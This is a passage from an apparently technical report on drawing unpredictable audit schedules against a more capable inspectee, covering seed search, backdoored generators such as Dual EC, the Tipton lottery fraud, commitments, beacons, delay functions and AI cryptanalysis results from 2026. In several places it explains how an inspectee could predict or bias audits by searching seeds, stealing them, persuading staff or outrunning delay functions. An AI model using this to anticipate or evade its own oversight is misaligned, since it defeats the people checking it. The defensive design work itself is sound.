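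Once audits have taken place, the inspectee can test a guessed seed by running the generator with it and checking whether the output matches the audits it has seen. Suppose the inspector rolls twenty ten-sided dice to make one seed for a year and visits one of 1,000 sites each day. There are 10^20 possible seeds, or about 66 bits. Each visit rules out 99.9% of the remaining wrong seeds. After seven visits, an average of 0.1 wrong seeds remain, so the inspectee will usually be left with the right one. If it could see only whether an audit took place each day, and the audit rate were 20%, it would need about three months of observation to identify the seed.

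The inspectee must still carry out the search. Educated Guesswork puts a calculation of nearly 2^60 steps within reach of a dedicated attacker, and 10^20 is only about 87 times as many. Bitcoin-mining machines consist mainly of chips that compute SHA-256, and efficient machines use about 20 joules per trillion hashes. Similar chips drawing 20 kilowatts in total could test 10^15 seeds a second, since one hash is enough to reject almost every wrong seed. Testing all 10^20 would take 28 hours and about 560 kilowatt-hours, roughly what some households use in two months.

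Each bit added to the seed doubles the work of searching for it. The table gives the time and energy for a full search, assuming the same 20 kilowatts of chips. On average, the inspectee would find the seed halfway through.

| Seed | Possible seeds | Time at 10^15 seeds a second | Energy at 20 joules per trillion seeds | Time for a quantum search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ten-sided dice | 10^20 | 28 hours | 560 kilowatt-hours | 2 hours |
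| 128 bits | 3 × 10^38 | 10^16 years | 11 million years of current world energy use | 460,000 years |
| 256 bits | 10^77 | 4 × 10^54 years | 2 × 10^22 times the Sun's lifetime output | 8 × 10^24 years |

The last column refers to Grover's algorithm, a method for a future quantum computer. An ordinary search of N seeds needs up to N tests, but Grover's algorithm needs about 0.8 times the square root of N, which effectively halves the length of the seed in bits. The column assumes that the quantum computer completes a million tests a second, which is optimistic. The tests also have to run one after another, so a million quantum computers working together would be only a thousand times as fast as one and would need about 460 years to find a 128-bit seed. Mathematicians have proved that no quantum algorithm can do much better than Grover's unless it exploits structure in the generator.

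A far more capable inspectee might build much more efficient machines. At room temperature, the theoretical minimum energy for erasing one bit of information is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. If testing a seed took only that much energy, an inspectee could search all 128-bit seeds with about as much electricity as the United Kingdom uses in a year. The same search for a 256-bit seed would need the lifetime output of nearly three trillion Suns. Computers that erase no information could in principle avoid this limit, but they would still have to work through 10^77 possibilities. A 256-bit seed takes the inspector no extra effort to use, so there is little reason to choose a shorter one.

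Twenty dice are enough in Orange County because officials draw and publish the seed after the votes have been counted, when knowing it no longer helps anyone to cheat. A seed used only once can still be unsafe if the audits are spread over time. If an inspector uses one 20-digit seed to select 200 sites and then visits them over six months, an inspectee that sees the first seven visits can search for the seed and learn the other 193 sites in about a day. Rescorla's advice that audits need unpredictability, "not unsearchability", applies only if nobody can use the early selections to predict the later ones.

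### How much randomness a repeated game needs

Budinich and Fortnow worked out what happens when a player runs short of random bits in matching pennies played for n rounds, with a payoff of 1 for winning a round and −1 for losing it. In the only equilibrium, each player tosses a fair coin in every round and therefore needs n random bits.

They prove that if one player has only (1 − γ)n random bits for n rounds, an opponent with unlimited computing power can win at least γ per round on average. With 66 bits for 100 rounds, γ is 0.34, which corresponds to the opponent winning 67 of the 100 rounds. The opponent lists every sequence of moves that the player's random bits could produce. In each round it predicts the move that appears in most of the remaining sequences, then crosses out those that don't match the player's actual move. The inspectee used the same process of elimination on the dice.

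The proof relies on the opponent gaining money, information or both in each round. If the remaining sequences are evenly split, the opponent can only guess, but the result eliminates half of them. If they all agree, it learns nothing but is certain to win. Budinich and Fortnow add the opponent's winnings to the number of bits of uncertainty it has eliminated, and show that this total rises by at least 1 per round on average. After n rounds, the average total is therefore at least n. At most (1 − γ)n of it can be information, because the player had no more random bits than that, so the opponent's average winnings are at least γn.

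The same bound shows how close to equilibrium the players can get. In a γ-Nash equilibrium, neither player can raise its average payoff by more than γ by changing its strategy alone. Such an equilibrium exists if and only if both players have (1 − γ)n random bits. To reach it, they can use all their bits in the first rounds and then follow a fixed pattern.

The opponent's strategy is usually impractical, because the list of possible sequences doubles with every random bit. Budinich and Fortnow find that if both players are limited to polynomial time, n^δ random bits are enough for an almost exact equilibrium in a game of n rounds, for any δ above 0 and large enough n. With δ = 1/2, for example, the number of random bits grows only as the square root of the number of rounds. This is possible if and only if one-way functions exist. If they do, both players can use a cryptographic generator,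 and anyone who could reliably win against it could use the winning strategy to distinguish the generator's output from true randomness. If one-way functions do not exist, neither do secure generators, and each player can predict the other.

In a further result, a player needs far fewer random bits, proportional only to the logarithm of the number of rounds, if its opponent must work within a fixed time limit and the player itself can compute for longer. An inspector facing a more capable inspectee is in the opposite position, so this result works against it.

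Hubáček and colleagues extended this work from matching pennies to all two-player zero-sum games in which no single action is always at least as good as the rest. They show that if one-way functions do not exist, a player can efficiently exploit any opponent whose number of random bits grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The player starts by playing safe and feeding the opponent's moves into a learning algorithm developed by Naor and Rothblum. After a number of rounds proportional to the length of the opponent's random string, the player predicts the opponent's next move and chooses the best reply.

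The proof guarantees a profit in only one round, so the average gain per round may be tiny. It is an open question whether an efficient player could always win a fixed amount per round. A player with unlimited computing power can do so if the opponent's randomness falls short of what equilibrium requires by a fixed fraction.

Hubáček and colleagues also describe games in which a constant number of random bits is enough for any number of rounds, because the players can deter each other from deviating by threatening punishment. Neither result applies directly to inspections, because the inspection game at the start of this report does not meet the conditions for either. But a shortage of random bits still harms the inspector, because an inspectee that works out the seed knows which occasions will not be audited. An audit rate of 20% uses about 0.72 random bits per occasion, so 66 bits last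 about 92 occasions against an inspectee with unlimited computing power. After that, the inspector has to find more random bits or audit every time.

The theorems also do not determine how long an inspector's seed should be. They describe what happens as games and seeds grow without limit, and "polynomial time" allows any fixed power of the input length, however large. The choice of 256 bits depends on how quickly the best known attacks could search for the seed, and on the assumption that nobody has a much faster attack.

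### What a more capable inspectee could do

Greater ability would barely help an inspectee try every 256-bit seed, but it might help the inspectee find a new algorithm for recovering the seed, exploit a mistake in the inspector's software, or steal the seed.

A new algorithm would exploit some pattern in the generator that human cryptographers had missed, as the attack using three visits exploited a pattern in the linear congruential generator. A partial break could be enough. If the algorithm halved the effective length of a 128-bit seed, the chips in the table could find the seed in about five hours. A 256-bit seed would still have 128 bits of protection after the same halving.

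A schedule needs to stay secret only until the last audit it covers, which gives it an advantage over an encrypted message, since an eavesdropper can store a message and wait decades for a way to read it. But the inspector is at a disadvantage because an inspectee that discovered an attack would have every reason to keep it secret, whereas academic cryptographers publish theirs.

Mistakes in software are a more familiar danger. For example, a programmer might take the seed from the computer's clock. If the clock counts seconds and the inspectee knows in which hour the program ran, even a 256-bit seed has only 3,600 possible values. The inspectee could try them all in no noticeable time, however secure the generator. Other mistakes include using the same seed on two machines, storing the seed in a log file, and replacing the secure generator with a programming language's default one.

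Stealing the seed requires no mathematics. A 256-bit seed is 32 bytes, less than a line of text, and a copy reveals every future audit that depends on it. The inspector may not notice the theft, because the original is still in place. An inspectee that can break into computers or persuade staff will probably find theft easier than inventing an attack on SHA-256, and longer seeds are no harder to steal.

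### What AI systems had achieved by late 2026

Recent results from AI systems give some evidence of how quickly a new kind of mind can make progress in cryptanalysis, the study of breaking codes. Their results on software need to be treated separately from their results on the underlying mathematics, because only the mathematical results would threaten a correctly written generator.

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, the company's model, first found flaws in software. It found exploitable ones in almost every program it examined, including several major encryption libraries. These flaws were programmers' errors in implementing sound algorithms. The claim comes from the model's developer, but it suggests that an inspector should expect a capable inspectee to find any mistake in the inspector's scheduling program.

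In July 2026, Anthropic reported that the same model had also found flaws in the algorithms themselves. One was in HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that HAWK had survived two years of expert review before the model, working largely alone for about 60 hours, found a hidden symmetry that roughly halved its effective key strength. The number of operations needed to recover a key for the smallest test version fell from about 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (SC Media, 2026) reports that a server with 96 processor cores then recovered a key in 3 hours and 42 minutes. HAWK's designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew the scheme, which no deployed system used, from the US government's selection process for new standards.

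The other result concerned AES, which an inspector might well use to generate a schedule. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers measure its safety margin by attacking versions with fewer rounds. The model made an existing attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack remains impractical and does not work on the full ten rounds. It also requires the attacker to choose an enormous amount of data for the cipher to encrypt, while an inspectee that watches audits sees only the outputs and does not choose the data.

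A bigger scare followed in November. In *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*, Metz describes false rumours over the Thanksgiving weekend that an AI company had broken 2048-bit RSA, which protects online banking and much else. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on some of the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two cryptographic standards based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). The attack applied only to variants that nobody uses.

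NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the quantum computer needed for the attack would require more atoms than the observable universe contains. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that a review group of 21 researchers estimated that the attack would take a number of operations with at least 302 digits, but also thought it reasonable to expect improvements. Anthropic conceded that the findings "lower our long-term confidence" in the two standards, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*.

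In October, TechRadar's *What AI mostly brings is persistence* reported that an internal Claude model had traced the origins of five seeds that the US National Security Agency had used to generate elliptic curves, another basis for encryption. The model took less than 30 minutes to solve the puzzle, which had been open for more than 25 years, and found no hidden weakness. The seeds themselves were already public. But a seed whose origin someone can work out is easier to guess than its length suggests, so an inspector should not make one up from names, dates or phrases.

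By early December 2026, no AI system had publicly broken SHA-256, the full AES or any other component an inspector would need for a sound generator. HAWK and the lattice standards belong to public-key cryptography, which relies on mathematical structure to let strangers exchange secrets or check signatures. A generator doesn't need that structure, so an attacker has fewer patterns to exploit. Outside experts checked both the HAWK and the lattice findings, so the evidence for them doesn't rest on company claims alone.

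This is weaker reassurance than it may seem, because the published results show only what laboratories looked for, found and chose to release. HAWK went from expert approval to a practical attack on its smallest version within days, and an inspectee much more capable than these models might find weaknesses that they cannot. NPR quotes the review group as recommending that designers combine schemes with different mathematical foundations and build systems in which a broken scheme is quick to replace. An inspector can follow the first recommendation by running two different generators from separate random seeds and adding their outputs modulo the number of sites. The inspectee must then predict both generators to predict the sum. This doesn't help if the inspectee can steal both seeds from the same computer.

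### Fresh random bits for every draw

The inspector can avoid depending on these assumptions by never reusing a seed. If it audits one day in five, it can roll a ten-sided die each morning and audit on a 0 or a 1. To choose one of 1,000 sites, it can roll three ten-sided dice. Past rolls contain no information about the next one, so the draw is unpredictable whether or not one-way functions exist.

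Larger samples need more random bits. There are about 2^717 ways to choose 200 units out of 1,000, so choosing among them with equal probability takes at least 216 rolls of a ten-sided die. That would be tedious by hand, but a computer with a physical source of randomness can produce as many bits in a fraction of a second. The inspector can also make a new, shorter seed for each draw and expand it with a pseudo-random generator. *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection*, by Calandrino, Halderman and Felten, recommends this for elections, with officials making a new seed each time they need a set of random numbers, and not before, so that no seed has to stay secret for long.

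When audits are spread over time, the inspector can draw each day's sites on that day, with new dice or a new seed. Past visits then don't help the inspectee predict later ones, and a stolen seed reveals at most one day's audits. If the inspector instead draws the whole year's schedule in January with perfectly random bits, the inspectee cannot calculate it, but anyone who copies the list knows all of that year's audits.

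## Influencing the source, and drawing the numbers jointly

Fresh random bits protect the draw from an inspectee that can only try to predict it by calculation, but not from one that can influence the dice, the software or the people who run the draw. Even a little influence may be enough to defeat that protection.

### Choosing among several draws

Suppose a violation has taken place, and a single audit draw would miss it with probability e. If the inspectee can have the draw repeated and keep the best of m independent draws, the inspector finds the violation only if every one of those draws would have found it. The violation therefore escapes with probability

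1 − (1 − e)^m.

The table shows how often the inspector still finds the violation, depending on how often a single draw would.

| Draws to choose from | Single draw finds it 99% of the time | Single draw finds it 90% of the time | Single draw finds it 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 20% |
| 2 | 98% | 81% | 4% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 0.00001% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.003% | practically 0 |

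If the inspectee can choose from 100 draws, restoring 99% detection requires each draw to miss the violation no more than about once in 10,000 times. If 10 of 1,000 units contain violations, the inspector must audit 599 units instead of 368.

If the inspectee can set b bits of the seed after seeing the rest, it can choose among 2^b draws, even if the draw is never openly repeated. Seven bits, less than one byte, give it 128 draws to choose from and cut the chance of detection from 99% to 28%. Setting b bits of the seed can do as much harm as getting b yes-or-no answers about the draw.

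Loose procedures also give people chances to influence the selection. Rivest considered letting each election precinct roll its own dice to decide whether it would face an audit, but worried that local officials might be tempted to repeat the roll until "no audit" came up. Holding one public ceremony for the whole state removes that opportunity. Someone who knows that the draw has picked number 292 can also spare that unit from an audit by moving it to number 293, so Calandrino and colleagues insist that officials fix the numbering before the selection begins. According to Cordero (2006), in *Election Audits*, none of the US states that required election audits specified how to make the random selection, and counties worked it out for themselves.

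### A generator with a back door

An inspectee can also affect the draw years in advance by influencing which generator the inspector uses. The best-known suspected case is Dual EC, a pseudo-random generator that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made a standard in 2006. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) trace its history in *Dual EC* and explain how anyone who holds one secret number can predict its output.

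Dual EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. There is a rule for adding such points, and sQ means the sum of s copies of Q. Computing sQ is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover s from Q and sQ. At each step, the generator multiplies P by its current state and takes the first coordinate of the result as its new state, s. It then computes sQ, drops 16 bits from its first coordinate and releases the other 240.

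Someone who knows a number d such that P = dQ can take one output, try the 65,536 possible values of the missing bits and reconstruct the point sQ. Multiplying this point by d gives d × sQ = s × dQ = sP. The first coordinate of sP is the generator's next state, from which they can calculate every later output.

An inspector who used Dual EC to choose among 1,024 sites might split each output into 24 ten-bit numbers, one for each visit. After 24 visits, the holder of d would have seen a complete output. Two more visits would usually show which guess at the missing bits was right, and the holder could then work out the rest of the schedule.

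Whoever chose the two points could easily have picked d first and calculated P from it. The points came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which said it had generated them in a secure, classified way. In 2004, someone working on the standard wrote in an email that the NSA had blocked the idea of generating Q by an open method, and that he was not allowed to discuss that idea in public. Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson announced the possible back door in 2007. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret number, and kept the standard. In 2013 the New York Times reported that classified NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its products.

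The back door certainly exists, but nobody has publicly produced d, so it is not certain that anyone has used it. To test how practical the back door was, Bernstein and other researchers replaced the points in several encryption programs with points for which they knew d. With 16 processors, recovering the state took between about a second and three hours, except where the program mixed in other values that the attacker had to guess.

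NIST's rules allowed users to generate their own points, but only products that used the NSA's points could get government certification. An inspector who insisted on certified equipment would have had to use the suspect points. Barker, Feldman and Witte (2015) announced that NIST had removed Dual EC from its recommendations "in response to public concerns". NIST mentioned concerns that the generator might contain an exploitable weakness but did not confirm that it did.

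Someone else may also take over a back door. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, investigated network equipment from Juniper Networks, which used Dual EC with the company's own Q. In 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in the software. Someone had replaced Juniper's Q with another, and with little else changed, an eavesdropper who knew the matching d could decrypt the traffic.

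Juniper had said in 2013 that its design protected against this, because a second generator processed the output of Dual EC before anything left the device. Checkoway and colleagues found that the second generator never ran in the default configuration. Resetting the second generator before each use also set a loop counter to its final value, so the program skipped the loop that was supposed to run that generator. Adding a second generator helps only if someone checks that it is working.

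### A lottery rigged from inside

Eddie Tipton's case involved no advanced mathematics. Tipton was the information-security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which ran lotteries for 33 US states. According to Forgrave's *The man who cracked the lottery*, the association's drawing computers were meant to create a seed from a Geiger counter's reading of radiation in the surrounding air. A pseudo-random generator would then calculate the winning numbers from that seed.

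Tipton added a few lines of code that first checked the date. If the draw fell on a Wednesday or Saturday evening, and on one of three dates in a non-leap year, the program used a predetermined seed instead of the Geiger counter. Hot Lotto, one of the games he targeted, had 10,939,383 possible results, but only a few hundred on those dates. Before each such draw, Tipton set a test computer to the right date and time, ran the program repeatedly, and wrote down the results. For the first draw he rigged, in Colorado in November 2005, he gave his brother a legal pad with about 35 sets of numbers on each sheet and told him to play them all.

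The draw's min-entropy fell from about 23 bits to about 8. An inspectee would gain less from this than a lottery player, who can buy a ticket for every remaining result. If an inspector audited 200 of 1,000 units and the software could produce only 300 different lists, the unit on the fewest lists would typically still be audited about 13% of the time. That is below the 20% needed for deterrence in the earlier examples, so a violation there would gain about 0.35 on average. If the software could produce only one list, the inspectee would know the whole draw.

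Tipton apparently altered the machine after it had gone through a security audit, according to Schneier on Security's *Hacking Lottery Machines* (2016). Investigators became suspicious only because someone tried to claim a $16.5 million prize anonymously. Colleagues then recognised Tipton's voice in a shop's video of the ticket being bought. Wisconsin had kept a computer used for a 2007 draw in storage, and the code was still in plain view on it, although prosecutors had at first believed he used a program that deleted itself.

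An inspectee that rigs an audit draw benefits when audits miss its violation. It has no prize to claim, so the inspector would probably have no suspicious winner to investigate.

### Why testing the output does not reveal tampering

Statistical tests of a source's output can find a loaded die or a broken sensor, but they can't show whether the inspectee can predict the numbers, however large the sample. A generator produces exactly the same numbers from a given seed whether or not the inspectee also knows that seed.

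Tipton's code would also have passed tests run on almost any day of the year, because on those days it used the Geiger counter as intended. On the rigged dates, each draw still produced an ordinary-looking set of numbers.

An attacker can also tamper with hardware. Becker (2013) described how to sabotage a chip's built-in random-number generator by fixing most of its internal bits at constant values. The generator then depends on only 32 random bits, but a cipher scrambles them well enough that the output still passes NIST's suite of randomness tests. An attacker who knows the constants has only about 4.3 billion possibilities to try. Inspecting the software would not reveal the sabotage, because it is in the chip.

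Dual EC is a less clear example, because it did fail some tests. In 2006, before NIST approved the standard, other cryptographers showed that its output had small biases. The biases were unrelated to the secret number, and NIST approved the generator anyway. In *A Formal Treatment of Backdoored Pseudorandom Generators*, Dodis, Ganesh and colleagues prove that a saboteur can build generators without such flaws. No efficient test can tell their output from random numbers, but anyone with the private key can predict it. The construction uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of the private key can read it. The generator in effect encrypts its next state with the saboteur's public key and outputs the result, which looks like noise.

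Dodis and colleagues also studied a popular remedy, hashing the generator's output before using it. This fails if the generator's designer knows which hash function the inspector will use. The generator can then, for example, try several outputs until it finds one whose hash begins with the bit it is meant to leak, revealing its state one bit at a time. Under certain assumptions about the hash function, the remedy works if the inspector adds to each hash input a random value that the designer did not know when designing the generator.

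### One honest contribution is enough

Since the inspector cannot prove that any one source is sound, it can combine several. Suppose three people each write down a number from 0 to 999, and officials add the numbers and keep the last three digits. If the numbers are 412, 77 and 803, the sum is 1,292 and the audit goes to site 292. Every site is equally likely as long as one person chose at random and the others did not know that number when they chose theirs, whatever numbers they wrote. For example, if the first two numbers add up to 489, a random third number still spreads the result evenly over all 1,000 sites.

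Each person must write their number without knowing the others. If the third person knew that the first two numbers added up to 489, they could send the audit to site 500 by writing 11.

Calandrino and colleagues designed a procedure for election audits around this idea. Election officials, parties, candidates and concerned citizens can all take part. Each participant receives five ten-sided dice in different colours, but may use other dice they trust more. They roll the dice ten times in private, such as at home, and write the 50 digits on a sheet. They seal the sheet in a signed envelope and put the envelope in a transparent locked box at the selection site. Once all the election results are final, officials open the envelopes in alphabetical order while observers watch and film. A computer combines the digits into a seed and calculates the sample. Officials publish all the sheets, so anyone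 can repeat the calculation without trusting the officials' computer.

Each sheet contains about 166 random bits, far more than the draw needs. Even if every die were so biased that it could show only three of its ten digits, a sheet would still contain about 79 bits, which is ample for a seed that nobody has used yet.

The alternative is to roll dice in public, once for every unit in the sample. Calandrino and colleagues object that people can watch a process without being able to verify it. An official might swap in a loaded die, or dab glue on one side and wipe it off before handing the die back. Observers cannot all examine the dice at the same time, and the first to do so could be the one who tampers with them.

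If each die supplies one digit of the unit's number, influencing a single die can make many units safe from inspection. Suppose an official can stop one of three dice from showing anything below 5. An accomplice who does not know which die it will be can still violate safely at every unit whose number contains only digits from 0 to 4, which is 125 of the 1,000 units. Rolling dice in the open is also slow. At five seconds a roll, selecting 400 units takes over half an hour, and tired officials and observers make mistakes.

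Calandrino and colleagues admit that open dice are easier to understand. That matters in public elections. Cordero reports having to give up technically better methods for simpler ones because of public perception, and some officials did not want dice because they associated them with gambling. Inspectors and inspectees under a treaty would probably accept a more complicated procedure.

The envelope procedure still depends on at least one honest sheet staying secret until all the sheets are in. An inspectee that knew every other sheet could try different digits for its own and calculate the resulting samples. If a random sample would detect its violation 99% of the time, the inspectee would need about 100 attempts on average to find one that did not. A very observant inspectee might film the dice through a window or read a sheet through its envelope. The participant whose number was seen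 would have followed every rule and would not know that the number no longer protected the draw.

### Tossing a coin by telephone

Two parties in different places can use cryptography in place of envelopes. In 1981 the computer scientist Manuel Blum described how a divorced couple who do not trust each other could toss a coin by telephone to decide who gets the car. An inspector and an inspectee can choose an audit site in a similar way:

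1. The inspector picks a random number x, adds a long string of random padding and sends the inspectee a hash of the two. This is its commitment.
2. The inspectee sends a number y of its own.
3. The inspector reveals x and the padding, and the inspectee checks that they produce the same hash.
4. Both sides add x and y and take the remainder after dividing by the number of sites.

The inspector cannot change x after seeing y, because it would need to find another input with the same hash. The inspectee has to choose y without knowing x. The padding prevents the inspectee from hashing all 1,000 possible values of x to see which one matches.

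The inspectee must not learn the site before the audit, so the inspector has to postpone the third step. The inspector calculates the site privately, carries out the audit and then reveals x. The inspectee can confirm afterwards that the inspector did not pick the site to harass it or to spy on something unrelated to the agreement.

A hash hides x only as long as the inspectee cannot reverse the calculation. A different kind of commitment, published by Torben Pedersen in 1991, is better against a more capable inspectee. The sender calculates g^x × h^r, where g and h are public elements of a suitable mathematical group and r is random. For every possible x there is exactly one r that gives the same result, so even unlimited computing power cannot recover x from the commitment. However, a sender able to solve a hard mathematical problem could reveal a different x later. No scheme of this kind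 can be unconditionally safe against both sides. In an audit the sender is the inspector, so the problem only has to be too hard for the less capable party.

### Quitting, and Cleve's theorem

The ordinary version of Blum's method also lets the person who reveals last learn the result first and refuse to continue if they dislike it, perhaps by blaming a computer failure. If the rule is then to start again, someone who wants heads and can quit once will get it 75% of the time.

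The problem grows with the number of cheats. If seven members of a group conspire to reveal their numbers last, and the group goes ahead without any missing numbers, the seven can choose among 2^7 = 128 combinations, because each can reveal or withhold a number.

In 1986 Richard Cleve proved that no exchange of messages can completely solve this problem if half or more of the participants may cheat. In any protocol with r rounds, some participant can bias the coin by an amount at least proportional to 1/r. Better encryption does not help, because a cheat only has to follow the rules until the right moment and then quit.

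The proof considers the result each of two parties would use if the other quit at a given point in the protocol. These fallback results agree only by chance before the first message, which for a fair coin means half the time, and always agree by the end. Agreement must therefore rise from 50% to 100% during the protocol, and at least one step must raise it by an amount proportional to 1/r, where r is the number of rounds. Around that step, one party knows something about the result that the other's fallback does not yet reflect. If it dislikes what it knows, it can quit and leave the other party with a biased result. More rounds make the bias smaller, and later cryptographers designed protocols that come close to Cleve's limit, but the bias never reaches zero.

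Cleve's theorem applies to one inspector facing one inspectee, because one cheat is half of a group of two. But the theorem is about producing a coin that is fair to both sides, and the inspector needs only to keep every unit's chance of an audit at or above the deterrence threshold. In the version where the inspector reveals x only after the audit, the inspectee sends y without knowing the result, so it has no reason to quit at one moment rather than another. If it refuses to send a number, the inspector can use 0 for y, and the draw is still random.

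Cleve's theorem still applies, but the party that can bias the result is now the inspector, which learns the result first and could abandon an audit it did not like. This harms deterrence less, since the inspector wants the audits to work, but the inspectee will want protection against such bias. The agreement could treat any failure by the inspector to open a commitment as a breach.

If the inspectee must take part after learning the result, the rules should give it the outcome it likes least whenever it quits. For example, if refusing leads to an audit of all its units, the inspectee cannot gain by refusing. This rule is harsh on an inspectee whose computer really has failed, but allowing for genuine failures would give a dishonest inspectee some extra draws.

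### Beacons that many parties run

Cleve's limit does not apply to a larger group with an honest majority. One such group, the League of Entropy, has run the randomness beacon drand since 2019. The beacon's main network publishes a new number every three seconds. The League's members include companies and universities in several countries.

When the members set up the network, they jointly create a secret key that none of them ever sees in full, and each keeps one share. In every round, each member uses its share to sign the round number. A fixed minimum of these partial signatures, usually just over half, combine into one complete signature, and its hash is the random number. Each round has only one valid complete signature, whichever members contribute to it. A member that refuses to sign therefore cannot change the random number, and refusals can delay it only if too few members remain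 to reach the minimum.

This solves the problem of quitting but introduces a different risk. If enough members pool their shares, they can calculate the number for any future round, even years ahead if the key does not change. Nobody else would notice, because the beacon would keep publishing the same numbers. An inspectee that secretly copied just over half the shares could do the same. So could an inspectee with a large quantum computer, because the signatures depend on the same kind of elliptic-curve problem as Dual EC, which such a computer could solve.

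A beacon's numbers are also public. If the inspector uses them alone, the inspectee learns the draw at the same time as the inspector, which is safe only when the inspectee can no longer change the conduct under audit. If the audit comes later, the inspector has to combine the beacon's numbers with a secret value.

A verifiable random function can do this. Silvio Micali, Michael Rabin and Salil Vadhan introduced the idea in 1999. The inspector creates a secret key and publishes a matching public key. For each audit, the inspector feeds the secret key and the latest beacon number into the function, which returns a random-looking value and a proof that the value is correct. The inspector uses the value to choose the site and publishes the proof after the audit. Only one value for each input has a valid proof, so the inspector can't substitute a different one, and nobody without the secret key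 can predict it.

A single public key removes the need for a new commitment at every audit, but anyone who copies the secret key can then calculate each draw as soon as the beacon publishes its number. The risk is worse if the other input comes from the inspectee, because an inspectee with the stolen key could test many inputs and submit the one whose draw suited it best.

Contributors who cannot choose their numbers can still influence the result by withholding them, as in the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Ethereum uses a shared random number to decide which of its members, called validators, will add the next blocks of transactions. Each validator contributes a signature that it cannot alter, so it can only choose whether to publish it. A validator that controls the last k turns can choose among up to 2^k results.

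Kaya Alpturer and Matthew Weinberg calculated in 2024 that a validator with 20% of the stake could use this to win 20.68% of the turns instead of 20%. In 2025 Ábel Nagy and colleagues described a further attack, in which the cheat also removes other validators' contributions. They found no statistically significant sign that anyone had manipulated the real network in these ways. The gain is small because Ethereum's cheats want slightly more turns on average and lose income when they withhold a block. An inspectee with one serious violation to hide might accept the loss and would need only one favourable draw.

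### Making the last contributor wait

A contributor has no reason to withhold or adjust its number if it cannot work out the result until the deadline has passed. A verifiable delay function, which Dan Boneh and colleagues defined in 2018, is meant to ensure this. It takes a set minimum time to calculate, even with many processors, but anyone can check the answer quickly. All participants submit their numbers openly before the deadline, and the delay function turns the combined numbers into the result. As with the envelopes, one honest contribution is enough. Quitting after the deadline has no effect because the others can finish the calculation themselves.

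The most common delay function repeatedly squares a number and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large fixed number, N. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so using more machines does not speed up a single calculation. However, anyone who knows the prime factors of N can take a shortcut, so the organisers must create N without anyone learning its factors. Even then, an inspectee with a powerful quantum computer could find them.

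Delay functions avoid the limit set by Cleve's theorem because the theorem does not account for calculations with a guaranteed minimum time. In 2025 Joseph Bonneau and colleagues proved that any protocol that produces a fair coin without an honest majority contains a delay function of some kind. An inspector and inspectee who want a fair joint draw but have no third party they both trust therefore have to rely on an assumption about how fast the other side can calculate.

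Suppose the others have all submitted their numbers one minute before the deadline, and the delay function takes an hour on the fastest known hardware. An inspectee whose hardware is more than 60 times as fast can learn the result of its own number before submitting it. With 100 such machines running in parallel, it can test 100 different numbers, which reduces the chance of detection from 99% to 37%. If its hardware is only 50 times as fast, adding more machines doesn't help.

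Experts have misjudged such speeds before. In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle that required nearly 80 trillion squarings in sequence, and estimated that solving it would take 35 years, even if the solver kept moving to faster computers. The programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after running an ordinary computer for about three and a half years. Another team, using specialised chips, was about to finish after two months.

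A new algorithm can weaken a delay function as much as faster hardware can. The Ethereum Foundation had planned to use a delay function called MinRoot, but cryptographers who studied it in 2023 found that a very large number of parallel processors could in theory compute it faster than its designers had assumed.

The inspector can allow for this with a longer delay. If the function takes a day instead of an hour, the inspectee has to be 1,440 times as fast to finish within the minute. But the inspector then has to wait a day for each draw, and it still has to guess how much faster the inspectee's best secret hardware and algorithms might be. If the inspectee is much more capable, the inspector has little basis for that guess.

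### When the inspectee can reach every contributor

Adding contributors helps most if they fail independently. If the inspectee has a 50% chance of corrupting each of ten contributors, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of corrupting all ten. If its chance with each is 95%, its chance of corrupting all ten is 60%, and the inspector would need 90 contributors to bring the chance of all being corrupted below 1%.

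It is doubtful that contributors are independent when one very capable party is trying to influence all of them. An argument that persuades one may persuade the others, and a flaw in a widely used chip or program affects everyone who relies on it. Contributors therefore protect the draw better if they differ in their equipment, location and reasons for taking part. Even without persuading anyone, the inspectee can predict the draw if it reads all the numbers in time, and can choose the draw if it reads all but one and supplies the last.

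The inspector should always contribute a number of its own, since it has the strongest interest in an honest draw. If the inspectee has corrupted the inspector too, an honest draw would not make the audits effective, because the inspector could ignore what they found. An otherwise loyal staff member may still be talked into revealing a number, so it's safer if a machine generates the number and no person sees it before the draw.

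A more capable party may also persuade the inspector to adopt a bad procedure, as the history of Dual EC suggests. A presentation at a 2004 NIST workshop justified the generator's slowness by claiming it offered "increased assurance". John Kelsey, one of the two NIST authors of the standard, wrote in an internal draft that he had reached "the limit of my competence" and asked for someone with the right mathematical background, such as "one of the NSA guys", to check the section. The people best able to judge the design worked for the agency that had supplied it. An inspector in that position is better off with a method it can check for itself, such as adding up numbers from dice, even if experts recommend something more sophisticated.

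If the inspectee knows or controls every contribution, combining them adds no unpredictability. The published sheets, proofs and signatures would all be in order, and the audits would find nothing wrong. The inspector would then have to audit everything or use a source that the inspectee can neither predict nor influence.

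## Physical and quantum randomness

A source that nobody has tampered with can still be predictable if its results follow from conditions the inspectee could measure, as with coins, dice and roulette wheels. The results of quantum measurements do not seem to follow from such conditions, and in some quantum experiments the inspector can check that nobody knew the results in advance.

### Coins and roulette wheels

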